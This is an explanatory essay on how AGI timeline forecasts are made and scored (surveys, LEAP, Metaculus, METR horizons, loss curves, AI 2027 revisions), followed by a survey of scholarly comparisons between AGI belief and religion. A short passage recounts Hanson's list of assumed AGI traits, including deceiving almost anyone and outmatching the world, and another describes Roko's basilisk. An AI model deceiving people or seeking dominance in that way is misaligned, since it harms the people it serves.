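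Because the formula squares the error, forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they believe. If Ann thinks an event is 70% likely and says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. It rises to 0.30 if she exaggerates and says 100%, and to 0.25 if she hedges and says 50%.

One score is weak evidence of skill, since the forecaster may just have been lucky. Judging skill takes dozens of questions, but AGI can arrive for the first time only once. So people score AI forecasters on nearer events, such as next year's test results, and hope that the skill carries over to forecasting AGI.

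A good short-term record is a reason to listen to a forecaster, but so far it hasn't shown which camp is right about when AGI will arrive. When Epoch AI looked at forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's AI test results and still differ by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what those results will lead to.

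### Surveys of AI researchers

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to ask the people who build AI. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Together, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, that date was 2060.

A large survey captures opinion across the field, including researchers who never give talks. But training neural networks doesn't teach anyone to forecast, and nobody scores the answers. Only about 15% of the people invited took part. The 13-year jump also suggests that many respondents weren't confident in their estimates, because the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is unlikely to justify such a large change by itself.

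The 2023 figure is also old. The researchers answered before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they reply, and long before the proofs of 2026. A speaker who says today that "AI researchers expect AGI in 2047" is reporting what they thought three years ago.

### A panel of experts and tested forecasters

Newer figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. It repeatedly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by predicting world politics in the early 2010s, so their record is mostly in a subject other than AI. Participants put some effort into their answers, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The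 Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

The panel's AGI question ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to meet two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
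- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The question resolves as yes if more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

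The 2050 date is easy to misquote because it assumes that AGI will arrive at some point. The median answers were an 80% chance that it ever arrives and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does, which makes the overall chance of AGI by 2050 only 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine median answers to separate questions. Neither these answers nor the 2023 survey supports the claim of a near-consensus among experts on AGI by 2035.

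But these forecasters may be too cautious, as they were in the 2022 tournament. In the same survey, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, and superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, testers published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

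In an earlier wave of the survey, the median expert expected AI to reach 33% on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of that set soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The forecast was clearly too slow, although later scores could be lower because the problems change over time.

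The panel has slightly raised its estimate of AI's impact. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 of the experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. All these answers came before Astra and the Riemann proof, and the next answers to the AGI question could be quite different.

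### How wording moves the answer

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The estimates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

The two dates are hard to reconcile. A job is made up of tasks, so a machine that does every task better than people could do every job. Slow adoption by businesses cannot explain the 69-year gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Perhaps people picture a surgeon or a plumber when they read "every occupation," but think more abstractly about "every task." A speaker can truthfully cite either 2047 or 2116 from the same survey.

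LEAP described three possible states of AI in 2030 and asked its experts what share of the panel would say that each one best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for the "rapid" scenario, and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. A critic objected to this interpretation in a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025).

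The critic was right, because these are different quantities. Suppose everyone is certain that in 2030, 23% of the panel will call progress rapid and 77% will disagree. The correct answer to LEAP's question would then be 23%, even though everyone would put the chance of a majority calling progress rapid at zero. According to an update in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute changed its report to match the question it had asked.

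The same critic recalled a much larger effect in one of the institute's surveys from 2023. When people were asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they had to answer in the form "1 in X", with some examples of unlikely events for comparison, the estimate was 750,000 times smaller, or about 1 in 15 million. Most people have no settled number for an event like this, so the format of the question influences their answer. Answers about AGI probably depend less on the format, since respondents can at least compare a date with their own lifetimes.

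### Prediction platforms

Anyone can forecast on a platform such as Metaculus, which combines the answers and gives more weight to recent ones. People can update their forecasts daily, so the combined forecast reflects news much faster than a survey does. The site publishes its rules and keeps scores.

The weak point of these forecasts is how the questions define general AI. Metaculus's best-known question about it requires one system to pass a long Turing test, answer exam questions, solve programming problems and assemble a model car from its instructions. A system that proved the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't assemble the car wouldn't count. Forecasters on that question are partly predicting progress in robotics, and people who quote their date as "when AGI arrives" may not know that.

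In 2020 the median forecast on that question was roughly fifty years away, but by early 2025 it was around 2031. That is a very large revision for a crowd that was supposed to have weighed the evidence already. Forecasters also have little to gain from accuracy here, because they may wait decades for their score. And they choose whether to take part, so people who find AGI exciting are probably over-represented.

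### Extending a measured trend

The most widely shared evidence for short timelines is a graph by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople have posted it over and over. It shows the time horizon of each leading model, which METR measures in three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each one takes them.
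2. A model attempts the same tasks, usually six times each.
3. METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that h had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent models have improved faster, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

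Turning this into a forecast requires choosing a threshold. Suppose AI will transform office work once it can reliably do tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Getting there from 3 hours, the figure for May 2026, takes 9.4 doublings. AI would reach the threshold in mid-2029 if each doubling takes four months, or in late 2031 if each takes seven.

Forecasters have to use judgement to decide what time horizon an AI would need to automate all of a company's coding. In that April update, Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from three years to one because a new Claude model had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. By August the same group was looking for other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether *any*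 finite time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding.

METR warns against reading too much into the numbers. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon means a model has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours. Results also vary a lot among tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

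The tasks are also tidier than most work because they have clear instructions and results a computer can check, while an office job involves colleagues, unstated aims and background knowledge. The comparison is with someone new to the project, who would take longer than the employee who normally does the work. By May the best models were getting too good for the test, and METR called any result above 16 hours unreliable.

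*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, published 20 November 2026) gives results from a new set of tasks, some much longer and some more open-ended. Models were still improving exponentially at work that a computer can check, but they did worse when the work required judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI tests for METR, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. This fits what Epoch AI found when it gave models its own office work.

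Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the deeper objection that AI ability has no proper scale. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody knows whether going from one-hour to two-hour tasks is as big an improvement as going from 100 hours to 200, although the two steps look identical on METR's graph. So the shape of the curve depends partly on what people chose to plot. This weakens claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" more than it weakens a forecast of the next measurement, which needs only the trend in that one quantity to continue.

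*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early data for each of four measures and comparing how well each curve predicted the later data. It reports strong evidence of a speed-up on three of the measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. But those three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. The fourth, in which models had only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

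### The loss curves of November 2026

On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released figures that OpenAI had previously kept private. They give each model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Two days later METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times faster. This means perplexity fell by roughly 2% a year before February and has fallen by 14% a year since.

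The sevenfold speed-up may have a more ordinary explanation than the start of an intelligence explosion. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, much of the steep part of the line reflects OpenAI catching up, and the line should flatten. The steep part also covers only nine months at one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions but doubts Toby Ord's suspicion that the bend comes from how OpenAI made the measurements.

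Loss also misses much of the progress. Mowshowitz notes that it hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet GPT-5 had already doubled GPT-4's score on the Hendrycks test. Most of that improvement came from later stages of training. On 4 December Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it doesn't capture the reinforcement learning that follows.

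The next day METR's researchers tried to explain why OpenAI's loss had fallen faster than its trend while two broader measures of ability had stayed on theirs. They hypothesized that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone tests this, the faster fall in loss is good evidence that pretraining has improved, but much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive.

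### The authors of *AI 2027* change their minds

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. They have been revising their forecasts publicly since then. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

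On 5 November, METR published the results of an inspection inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

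Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

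The forecasters were open about their mistake. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one METR's figures implied. If METR is right, that forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.96² = 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. They deserve credit for publishing a number that could embarrass them. But their forecast moved years later in one winter and years earlier by the next, so it could easily move again.

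Others who follow the same evidence weren't persuaded. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, mainly disputes the economics of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had reported in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that if it really made them even 7 times faster, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models.

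OpenAI had asked its own researchers a question of that kind. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the newest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. By the same method, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The companies and questions differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is a good reason to distrust the polls. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic's researchers have also had more computing power for experiments, which would explain much of the faster progress.

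*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread by a pseudonymous blogger, gives another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, and the blogger suspects that this was the same one-off gain arriving later. If so, progress should continue at the new rate, whereas if AI is causing the speed-up, each better model should speed up the work on the next. The two explanations predict different rates of progress for 2027, so the coming year's measurements should favour one of them.

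### Stage dates and scored dates

| Forecast | Made | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2,778 researchers | Late 2023 | Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | Late 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
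| The same panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues, six authors | November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Forecasts differ partly because forecasters are predicting different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists half a dozen things that people call a "timeline", from the first system with some ability to the point where human decisions no longer matter. He gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. That is compatible with a long wait for AGI as LEAP defines it, which covers every non-physical occupation and has a limit on cost.

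Survey results also depend on who answers. The team behind *AI 2027* ran an open survey about 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the participants' median forecast for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. They were about right on that year's benchmarks, so it would be unfair to dismiss them as poor forecasters. But people who fill in a survey by that team are more likely than most to expect AGI soon.

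The largest real disagreement is over what happens after AI masters AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly learn everything else. Tadepalli points out that METR's report contains no evidence about that step, and finds it plausible that progress will slow in fields where success is hard to define and data are hard to collect. The weak results on METR's judgement tasks support him a little, but language models have kept gaining abilities that nobody trained them for, which supports *AI 2027*'s prediction.

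Company leaders generally give earlier dates than the LEAP panel. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts their predictions of human-level AI between 2026 and 2029 with the much slower progress the median LEAP expert expected. Hassabis gives a 50% chance by the end of the decade, far earlier than LEAP's late 2050s, though the November forecasts by Lifland and his co-authors are even earlier than his. A speaker who names 2028 is within the range of careful forecasts, but an audience should know that the largest panels disagree.

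Company leaders' recent forecasts have been more accurate than the record since 1950 would suggest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated progress, AI experts had somewhat underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18.

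By that rule, the system that Altman promised in August for the end of the year would arrive between December 2026 and August 2027. But Todd's comparison covers only a year and a half and mostly measurable progress. We can't use it to adjust company leaders' dates for AGI, because they usually don't say how to judge whether their predictions have come true.

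## What makes a belief about AI religious?

Many people who expect AGI soon also expect it to cure most diseases, make everyone rich or kill everyone. Scholars were comparing such expectations with religion long before chatbots existed, though a forecast with a date and a probability doesn't by itself look much like a religious belief. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on what counts as a religion, and scholars of religion disagree about that.

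### Three ways to define religion

Some definitions of religion are based on content, meaning what people believe in. In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion as "belief in spiritual beings". That includes Christianity and ancestor worship but leaves out forms of Buddhism without gods, so later scholars wanted a broader definition. The psychologist William James described religion as the belief in "an unseen order" and in living in harmony with it. An impersonal law such as karma would count as such an order.

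Other definitions are based on what a belief does for people. The sociologist Émile Durkheim defined religion as beliefs and practices about sacred things that unite people into "one single moral community" (quoted in Encyclopedia.com's *Religion*). The theologian Paul Tillich defined it as whatever concern organises a person's values. Under such definitions, Marxism and nationalism can be religions, while a Thai villager who wears an amulet against forest spirits may only be practising magic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion*.

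A third approach relies on family resemblance. Religions share many features, but no single feature has to be present in all of them. The encyclopedia illustrates this with five traits, any three of which are enough:

- belief in superempirical beings or powers
- ethical norms
- worship rituals
- a belief that taking part brings benefits
- a sense of being a distinct community

A way of life with only two of the traits might be a "quasi-religion". "Superempirical" means beyond observation and not produced by anything observable. A superintelligence, however powerful, would not be superempirical, because engineers would have built it out of chips.

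Maria and Tom are imaginary people who both expect AGI by 2030. Maria belongs to a group that hopes to live forever in computers, and she has arranged her life around helping to bring that about. Tom is a programmer who has seen METR's graph, thinks the trend will continue, and is wondering whether to retrain.

| Definition of religion | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Tylor: belief in spiritual beings | No | No |
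| James: living in harmony with an unseen order | Yes, if she thinks the universe is heading towards machine minds | No |
| Durkheim: a moral community around sacred things | Yes, if her group treats its goal as sacred | No |
| Tillich: the concern that organises a person's values | Yes | No |
| Any three of the five traits | Borderline, with norms, benefits and community | No |
| Three traits, including superempirical beings or powers | No | No |

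Tom expects AGI by the same date as Maria, but he isn't religious by any of these definitions. So a short timeline doesn't make a belief religious, though the other things a person hopes for and does because of the belief might. A critic who calls Maria's belief a religion and a friend who denies it may still agree about everything she thinks, just as Brockman and Marcus could agree about Astra.

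The three-trait threshold is low enough to include a football supporters' club, which has norms, benefits and a strong sense of community. A definition that somebody simply adopts can't be false, but it can be nearly useless, like the encyclopedia's example of defining religion as "ice-skating while singing". Anyone who calls belief in AGI a religion should therefore explain which definition they are using and what else it would include.

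### Implicit religion

Scholars who study AI believers often use the idea of implicit religion, which covers commitments and practices that function as a religion for people who don't call them religious. Edward Bailey, who developed the idea, gave several definitions in the encyclopedia entry *Implicit Religion*, including "intensive concerns with extensive effects". He also endorsed the popular opinion that "everybody has a religion of some sort".

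CRA's *Edward Bailey and Implicit Religion* acknowledges that critics have long found the idea of implicit religion too vague to be very useful. Training for a marathon could count as one, since it is an intensive concern that affects what a runner eats, when she sleeps and whom she sees. And if everybody has an implicit religion, we learn nothing special about AI researchers by finding that they have one. The idea is more useful as a reason to look closely at what people do than as a way to judge whether they are religious.

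The anthropologist Beth Singler uses it more precisely in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, about a thought experiment that caused uproar on the web forum LessWrong in 2010. A user called Roko imagined a future superintelligence that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. Just reading about the idea would put you at risk, so it was named after the basilisk, a mythical reptile that kills anyone who looks at it.

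Roko's argument closely resembles Blaise Pascal's 17th-century wager. Pascal argued that even if God's existence is uncertain, the reward for believing is infinite, so it is rational to bet on God. Roko replaced infinite reward with terrible punishment, but both arguments depend on multiplying a small probability by an enormous stake. They also share a weakness, since a different god might punish people who believe for the sake of a bet, and a different superintelligence might punish people who helped build its rival.

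Orbiter's *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Artificial Intelligence* reports that Singler told a journalist it was interesting to see an "explicitly secular community" adopt religious categories and stories. In this case the two arguments share a structure as well as a tone. But the resemblance is only between the arguments, and most people who expect AGI have never worried about the basilisk.

### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

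Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most detailed case for comparing beliefs about AI to religion. He starts from apocalypticism, the belief that a higher power will soon end or transform the present world and that a perfected world will follow. In ancient Jewish and Christian writings, such as the Book of Revelation, an apocalypse is the unveiling of God's plan, which ends well for the faithful, rather than a catastrophe as in everyday English. A millenarian movement expects an imminent, total and collective transformation of life on earth, whether or not its members believe in God.

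Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, found three elements of ancient apocalypticism in popular books on robotics: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly one, and new bodies to live in it. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, sets out the full argument, mainly from two books each by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. It goes like this:

1. *Dualism.* The ancient writers divided the world into good and evil. Moravec and Kurzweil divide people into a valuable mind and a body that holds it back.
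2. *Alienation.* The faithful suffered because evil ruled the world. For Moravec and Kurzweil, we suffer because we learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death.
3. *A new world.* In place of God's kingdom there is cyberspace, which spreads until the universe is one enormous thinking computer. Kurzweil expects "dumb" matter to become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence".
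4. *New bodies.* The saved would receive glorified, angelic bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to move their minds into machines, which might also bring back the dead by simulating them.
5. *A guarantee.* God had ordained the ancient outcome. In the modern version evolution does, or what Kurzweil calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, under which orderly systems such as human culture must grow exponentially.

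The fourth step is mind uploading. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec imagined a robot surgeon operating on an awake patient. The surgeon scans a thin layer of brain, writes a program that behaves exactly as that layer does, connects the program in its place and removes the tissue. It repeats this until the skull is empty and the patient's mind is running on a computer.

If the surgeon instead leaves the brain intact and builds the copy beside it, two people will remember being the patient, and the original patient will still die. Moravec and Kurzweil reply that a person is a pattern, so an exact copy is as good as the original. That is a philosophical claim, which no measurement of computing power could confirm.

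Geraci's quotations support his reading of these books, and Kurzweil himself openly described his work as a "spiritual quest" and wrote that we need a new religion. But the match is looser than the list suggests. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an excerpt from a later book, Geraci notes that most ancient apocalyptic believers objected only to the bodies of sinful humanity, not to bodies in general. Moravec objects to bodies because they are slow and wear out. His scheme has no equivalent of sin and no judgement, although the Last Judgement is a central scene in Revelation.

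Some of the enthusiasts don't accept all five steps. Geraci mentions the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

Geraci treats Apocalyptic AI as one branch of transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and bounded intelligence. Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, one of the movement's main organisations, in 1998. Transhumanist groups generally call themselves philosophical or scientific, but Geraci calls them religious, using the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as working out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. That definition is broad enough that it would also cover many superhero comics, but Maria's group would be a stronger case because its members want to become superhuman themselves and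 have organised around that hope.

### Did the idea come from Christianity?

Geraci claims that belief in transcendent machines and uploading is "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". This is a stronger claim than saying the beliefs are similar, since similar beliefs can arise separately. An obvious alternative explanation is that people everywhere fear death and like the idea of plenty. For example, China's first emperor sent expeditions to find an elixir of immortality two centuries before Christ. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, compares AI's leaders with the alchemists of Renaissance Prague, who also promised wealth and long life to rulers with money to spend.

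Geraci's best evidence for religious influence is his comparison with Japan. Shinto recognises a sacred power, *kami*, in trees, rocks and things people make. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. In 1928 some Japanese prayed to a golden automaton that the biologist Makoto Nishimura had built to celebrate the emperor's accession. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "the Buddha-nature within them", which gives them a place in Buddhist salvation without anyone having to leave their body. Geraci concludes that a culture's religion affects how its people receive robots, and that the Western story isn't the only one.

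The second conclusion is sound, since a single example is enough to establish it. The first is harder to support by comparing two cultures that also differ in their economies, labour markets and comic books. In Japan, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son made one of the grandest claims in this debate when he told his shareholders that he was born to bring about superintelligence. Son may have picked up the story while studying in California, but that would mean people can adopt it without the religion. Geraci concedes that nobody could have predicted from ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds into robots.

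Ali (2019), in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, accuses Geraci of describing a Western tradition as if it were everyone's, with phrases such as "our traditionally religious concerns". Ali thinks Geraci also leaves out race and Christian Europe's long conflict with Islam. The medieval prophet Joachim of Fiore, whose ideas about a coming perfect age influenced many later movements, identified Saladin as an Antichrist. These criticisms of Geraci's omissions are fair. Ali also suggests that talk of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's prospects, may be a strategy for preserving white dominance. But the evidence is largely about who belongs to the movement and where its ideas came from, which doesn't establish why its members worry. A wish to preserve white dominance would hardly explain why Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent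 computer scientists, has co-signed warnings about extreme risks from AI.

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that modern technology and religion "have evolved together". He meant this "literally and historically", not as a comparison, according to the passage quoted in Scialabba's *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*. Stalder's review of the book says that the ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Erigena taught that the mechanical arts, once seen as a distraction from spiritual life, could partly restore the likeness to God that Adam had lost. Monks inherited the idea, followed by Francis Bacon and other founders of modern science. Noble traces it into nuclear weapons, space flight, genetic engineering and AI, and his chapter on AI is called "The Immortal Mind".

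One of Noble's vivid examples is that Buzz Aldrin took communion on the moon. This shows what Aldrin believed, but the rocket's flight didn't depend on his faith. Metanexus' review of Noble's book suggests that the influence ran the other way. On this account, people wanted better tools anyway, but in a Christian culture they had to show that true religion approved, or their neighbours might suspect them of worldliness or magic. Stalder adds that Noble lumps all kinds of Christianity together, so it is hard to tell how much this one idea mattered.

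AI is a difficult case for Noble, because several of its founders, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, were atheists. But people can inherit a religion's stories without its faith. In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal wrote that man would have to decide "whether to abandon his body or his life" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Of God and the Machine*), and that "it is the brain that counts". Bernal was a communist and an atheist, but he called his book *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, after the three traditional enemies of the Christian soul.

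### Hanson's sacred machine

In *AGI Is Sacred*, the economist Robin Hanson makes a different comparison, which doesn't depend on where the idea came from. He argues that when people treat something as sacred, they set it sharply apart, refuse to trade it for ordinary goods, and imagine it as free of decay, mess and internal conflict. Ancient peoples had many gods with various strengths and failings, but Christians came to worship one who was eternal, all-knowing and perfectly good, qualities that went well beyond anything they thought he had done.

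Hanson thinks people have idealised AI in the same way. If past trends simply continued, he would expect many specialised systems from competing organisations, each rising for a time and then becoming obsolete. In discussions of AI risk he finds something much grander. He lists 13 features that people commonly assume AGI will have, including these:

- There is one unspecialised kind, at least as good as people at everything.
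- It has no internal conflicts and follows a single coherent plan.
- It never suffers from software rot, the gradual decline that makes programs harder to modify until someone replaces them.
- Its values sit in a separate part that can stay fixed forever.
- It can persuade or deceive almost anyone.
- It emerges suddenly from much weaker systems and may outmatch the rest of the world combined.

This list is useful because each item can be compared with real systems. Several items look wrong so far. Competing companies sell many models and replace them within months, and even the best models fell short in Epoch's office tests. That resembles Hanson's ordinary future more than the sacred one. But he also expected most AI to do fairly narrow tasks, whereas general models have taken over much of the work that specialised programs used to do.

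Convenience could also explain some of the idealisation. Economists assume perfectly rational buyers and physicists assume frictionless slopes because simple cases are easier to reason about. The list alone is not enough to establish whether its features come from reverence or convenience. To show that AGI is sacred to someone, Hanson would need evidence that the person resists correction, for example by continuing to insist on a single flawless machine after seeing several flawed ones.

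### TESCREAL and technological salvation

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined a name for the beliefs that they think drive the pursuit of AGI. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, spells out the acronym:

- *Transhumanism*.
- *Extropianism*, an early form of transhumanism that looks forward to space settlement and many kinds of "posthuman" minds.
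- *Singularitarianism*, the expectation that people will create superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- *Cosmism*, which is close to extropianism.
- *Rationalism*, here meaning the community around LessWrong, which tries to improve how people reason and decide.
- *Effective altruism*, the attempt to do as much good as possible using evidence and reason.
- *Longtermism*, the view that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

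Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the TESCREAL bundle. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and argue that its discriminatory attitudes survive among people building AGI. They want researchers to work on defined tasks instead of AGI.

The link with eugenics has some basis. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But an idea's origins don't determine how people use it now. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also invented statistical regression, and economists use regression without sharing his views on breeding. Gebru and Torres therefore need evidence about present attitudes as well as origins. Descent from eugenics also wouldn't make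 a belief religious. Torres argues separately that the bundle is "a new, secular religion" in which people create heaven themselves, and that atheists invented it to replace the meaning and hope they had lost.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan grants that the "TESCREAL" label can help outsiders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to halt AI research because he expects a superintelligence to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives that AI could have saved. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will largely determine it. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant.

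Brennan's main objection is that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also thinks Torres defines religion too broadly. If a community that works for a better world is a religion, Brennan is "all for religion". This reply doesn't fully answer Torres, who is also talking about a promise of paradise, which most charities don't make. But the first objection is strong, because the label covers a group of related ideas, and one has to read what a particular company head has written to find out which of them he believes.

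The science writer Adam Becker covers much of the same material in *More Everything Forever* (2025), but is more interested in the promise that connects it. Farrell, in his review of the book, quotes Becker's name for this promise, the "ideology of technological salvation", which amounts to "align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest". Becker argues that its followers imagine a future with unlimited energy, time and resources, and so avoid the political problems that limits create.

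"Salvation" is a fair word for what people expect when they think AI will solve every problem, but much less fair for the expectation that AI will find a malaria vaccine, which is a hope about medicine. Someone who thinks we needn't settle how to share water or land, because a superintelligence will soon abolish scarcity, is relying on a future power instead of making decisions now. Farrell adds that such hopes aren't inherently stupid and that most people who hold them are sincere.

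### What survives in the companies' promises

Geraci relies on four books that Moravec and Kurzweil wrote between 1988 and 2005. Company heads today promise something rather different, so his five steps are worth revisiting.

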